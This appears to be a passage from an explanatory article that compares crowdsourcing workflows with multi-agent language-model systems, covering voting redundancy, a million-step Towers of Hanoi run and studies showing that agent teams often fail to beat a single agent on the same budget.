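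To test Mechanical Novel, the team asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose between the chain's stories and stories from a single prompt. The chain's stories won clearly on originality, by 137 votes to 63, and on imagery, by 124 to 76. They also led overall, by 112 to 88, but a gap that large would occur about one time in ten if workers had no preference. The single-prompt stories were slightly ahead on plot and coherence. The original crowd's rounds of revision also made stories richer but no more coherent.

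### Five calls aren't five people

When five workers each rewrite a sentence, their versions reflect different knowledge and habits. Versions from five calls to one model differ only through random word choice or differences in the prompts, because every call draws on the same training. After rebuilding crowdsourcing workflows with language models, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that models need more varied prompts and more deliberate intervention to give varied answers, although they did not test this systematically.

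They ran into this problem when they asked the model how to improve a story. Early suggestions were generic, such as adding more detail, and the model repeated them from round to round. Giving it a list of banned suggestions seemed to make it repeat them even more. This seems to contradict what Wu's students found, but their prompts were short, while the story prompt contained a lot of text and asked the model both to think of a suggestion and to avoid the old ones.

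Generating suggestions freely and then filtering them worked. Separate prompts checked whether each suggestion repeated an earlier one, was already in the story, or was a piece of new text rather than a suggestion. These checks removed 43 of 100 suggestions. Discarding nearly half the work would be hard to justify if people were paid to do it, but model calls are cheap enough to make it reasonable.

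Voting is harder to repair. Agreement among strangers is some evidence that their answer is right, but several calls to the same model may agree only because they share a mistake, as crowds do on misleading questions. Varying the prompt or using different models helps somewhat, though Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found little consensus in the literature on how far a model's consistency indicates accuracy.

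Ordinary software did the checking wherever possible. In the Soylent chain, a program checked that the passage existed, that the rewrite was shorter and that no quotation had changed. Human workers had not needed the check that the passage existed, and they mostly knew not to alter quotations. However, the model had difficulty detecting whether an edit had changed the meaning, which was half the job of Soylent's Verify workers.

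Meanwhile, crowds were losing some of their variety. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues as evidence that workers had come to rely on language models for writing tasks. A requester who paid five such workers might unknowingly receive five answers from the same model. Some of the Mechanical Turk workers who voted on the stories may also have used a language model.

### A million moves without a mistake

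Redundancy can still work very well with a single model if its mistakes are mostly independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

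"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle one move per call. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The program collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model had become confused.

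The arithmetic shows why a few votes are enough. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, then:

```
chance that one move is right:      1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
chance that all s moves are right:  the chance for one move, to the power s
```

When its answers were short, the model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, calling it once per move would produce about 1,049 mistakes. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. In the full run, every move was correct.

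The mistakes were not completely independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. This happened considerably more often than that before the program discarded suspicious answers, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The method still worked because the right answer was the most common one.

This is the strongest result so far for very small steps, and it answers the worry that long chains will fail. Soylent's checkers let through so many errors that even a five-step chain would usually have failed, whereas this chain of more than a million steps succeeded. However, Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy, and they describe the experiment as a test of carrying out a plan, not devising one. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because the positions of the disks contain all the information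 the next call needs about the work so far. Ought's relay players would have had to fit a half-finished program and the reasoning behind it into a note that short.

In a preliminary version, some model calls divided the task themselves and others voted on the divisions. This version gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but that is again a task with a well-known procedure.

The advantage of tiny steps also shrinks as models improve. Suppose each answer covered 10,000 moves instead of one, and the program still required a lead of three votes. If the model made an error in one of every 1,000 moves, almost every answer would contain a mistake, and by the paper's cost formula the task would be about 22,000 times as expensive. At one error in a million moves, it would cost only about 1% more. These estimates assume that models stay equally accurate throughout a long answer, but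 Meyerson and colleagues argue that accuracy drops partway through.

### Which jobs a team can share

Most jobs don't come with a list of correct steps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) let models divide the work. (The lead author is not the Kim who led Mechanical Novel.) They compared a single agent, meaning a model that works in repeated steps and can use tools such as web search, with four kinds of agent team. The study covered 260 combinations, using up to nine models and six sets of tasks.

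In one kind of team, a coordinating agent split the job, gave out the parts and combined the results. In another, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Average success rates were:

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
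| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning how to craft items in *Minecraft* | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Splitting financial analysis among agents worked well because one could read company filings while others looked at regulatory news and the effects on operations. Each part made sense on its own, like the headings in CrowdForge's article about New York City.

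The crafting tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. This resembles Turkomatic's step for acquiring a writing utensil, and it suggests that models also sometimes divide a job into parts that look sensible but aren't worth delegating.

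Kim and colleagues found that teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, and that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. The newest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models succeed more often alone, so if this threshold holds, teams should now help with fewer of these tasks. But the 45% figure is rough, because the statistical model behind it explained only a little over a third of the variation in results not used to fit it.

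Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but by their figures a team with a coordinator used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and that companies charge for.) Some of the gain in financial analysis could therefore have come from more computation. The losses on crafting are harder to attribute to this difference, since the teams did worse despite using more computation.

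### The same budget, split or whole

Agents can now often finish programming work that would take a person a day without anyone dividing it up, so splitting the work is worthwhile only if the benefit justifies the extra model calls. Many published comparisons test a whole team of agents against one quick answer from a single model, which is a bit like comparing CrowdForge's 36 workers with a writer who stopped early.

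Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine studies for this problem. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with repeated answers from one model. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than methods that used repeated answers or a similar budget.

The audit includes a clear example from work by Choi and colleagues in 2025. A single answer from a model was right 67.0% of the time. When five agents answered separately, a majority vote on their answers was right 74.7% of the time. After the agents debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%, so the debate undid part of the gain from the extra answers. Seeing earlier guesses had done similar harm on one of Little's blurred passages.

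Debate doesn't necessarily divide a question, so it is only indirect evidence about factored cognition. Tran and Kiela (2026) ran a more direct test in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They used questions that require linking several facts in sequence and gave each design the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. In two designs, one model planned how to split the question, and others worked on the parts either in sequence or at the same time. In the other three, agents worked on the whole question in different roles, debated it, or answered it separately and had a judge choose among their answers.

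| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Split, in sequence | Split, in parallel | Roles | Debate | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

These are averages over four models and two sets of questions. At 100 tokens, no design had room for useful reasoning, and the Gemini models didn't keep closely to their limits, so the first row is not very informative. At 10,000 tokens, the designs in which agents worked on the whole question had nearly caught up with the single agent, while the two that split the question were still about three to four points behind.

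Tran and Kiela offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Notes written from a document can't contain more information about the answer than the document does. Someone who has the document could always write the same notes and answer from them, so the best possible reader of the document can't do worse than the best possible reader of the notes. CrowdIA's final workers had only notes, with no way to recover the terrorist's job at the stock exchange.

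The argument doesn't cover readers who miss things, as real models and people do. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the sequence of smaller steps beat the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not put the sequence ahead. Splitting a task may therefore help most when the material is badly garbled rather than merely long, although these tests used one fairly small model.

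A team faces a harder task when no agent starts with all the evidence. Suppose three people each hold a card marked 0 or 1, and the question is whether the total is odd. Nobody can learn anything about the answer from only two cards, so the team has to combine all three. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave debating agents different parts of the evidence for a multiple-choice question, and they did worse than random guessing among the four options. The experiment used only one model, but it shows that agents who can talk to each other don't necessarily share and combine what they know.

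*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on interactive household tasks described in text. Each design got the same number of calls for improving its prompts. The team succeeded on 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The model was much smaller than those now used for long jobs, so it may have been too weak to plan or criticize well.

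None of these experiments involved a full day's work, and splitting may have more of an advantage on larger jobs. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with more. This measures efficiency, not the quality of the applications, and total token use kept rising as agents were added.

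*WybeCoder* (2026) reports more encouraging results from programming tasks where a computer can verify the code. With GPT-5, a system that split problems into subgoals kept benefiting from extra calls up to about 1,200, while agents that worked through a problem in sequence did better to start a fresh attempt after about 22. A subgoal can share useful results with the rest of the job, and a formal check can reject a faulty piece without a vote. CrowdCode's tests gave its workers weaker protection against faulty pieces, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
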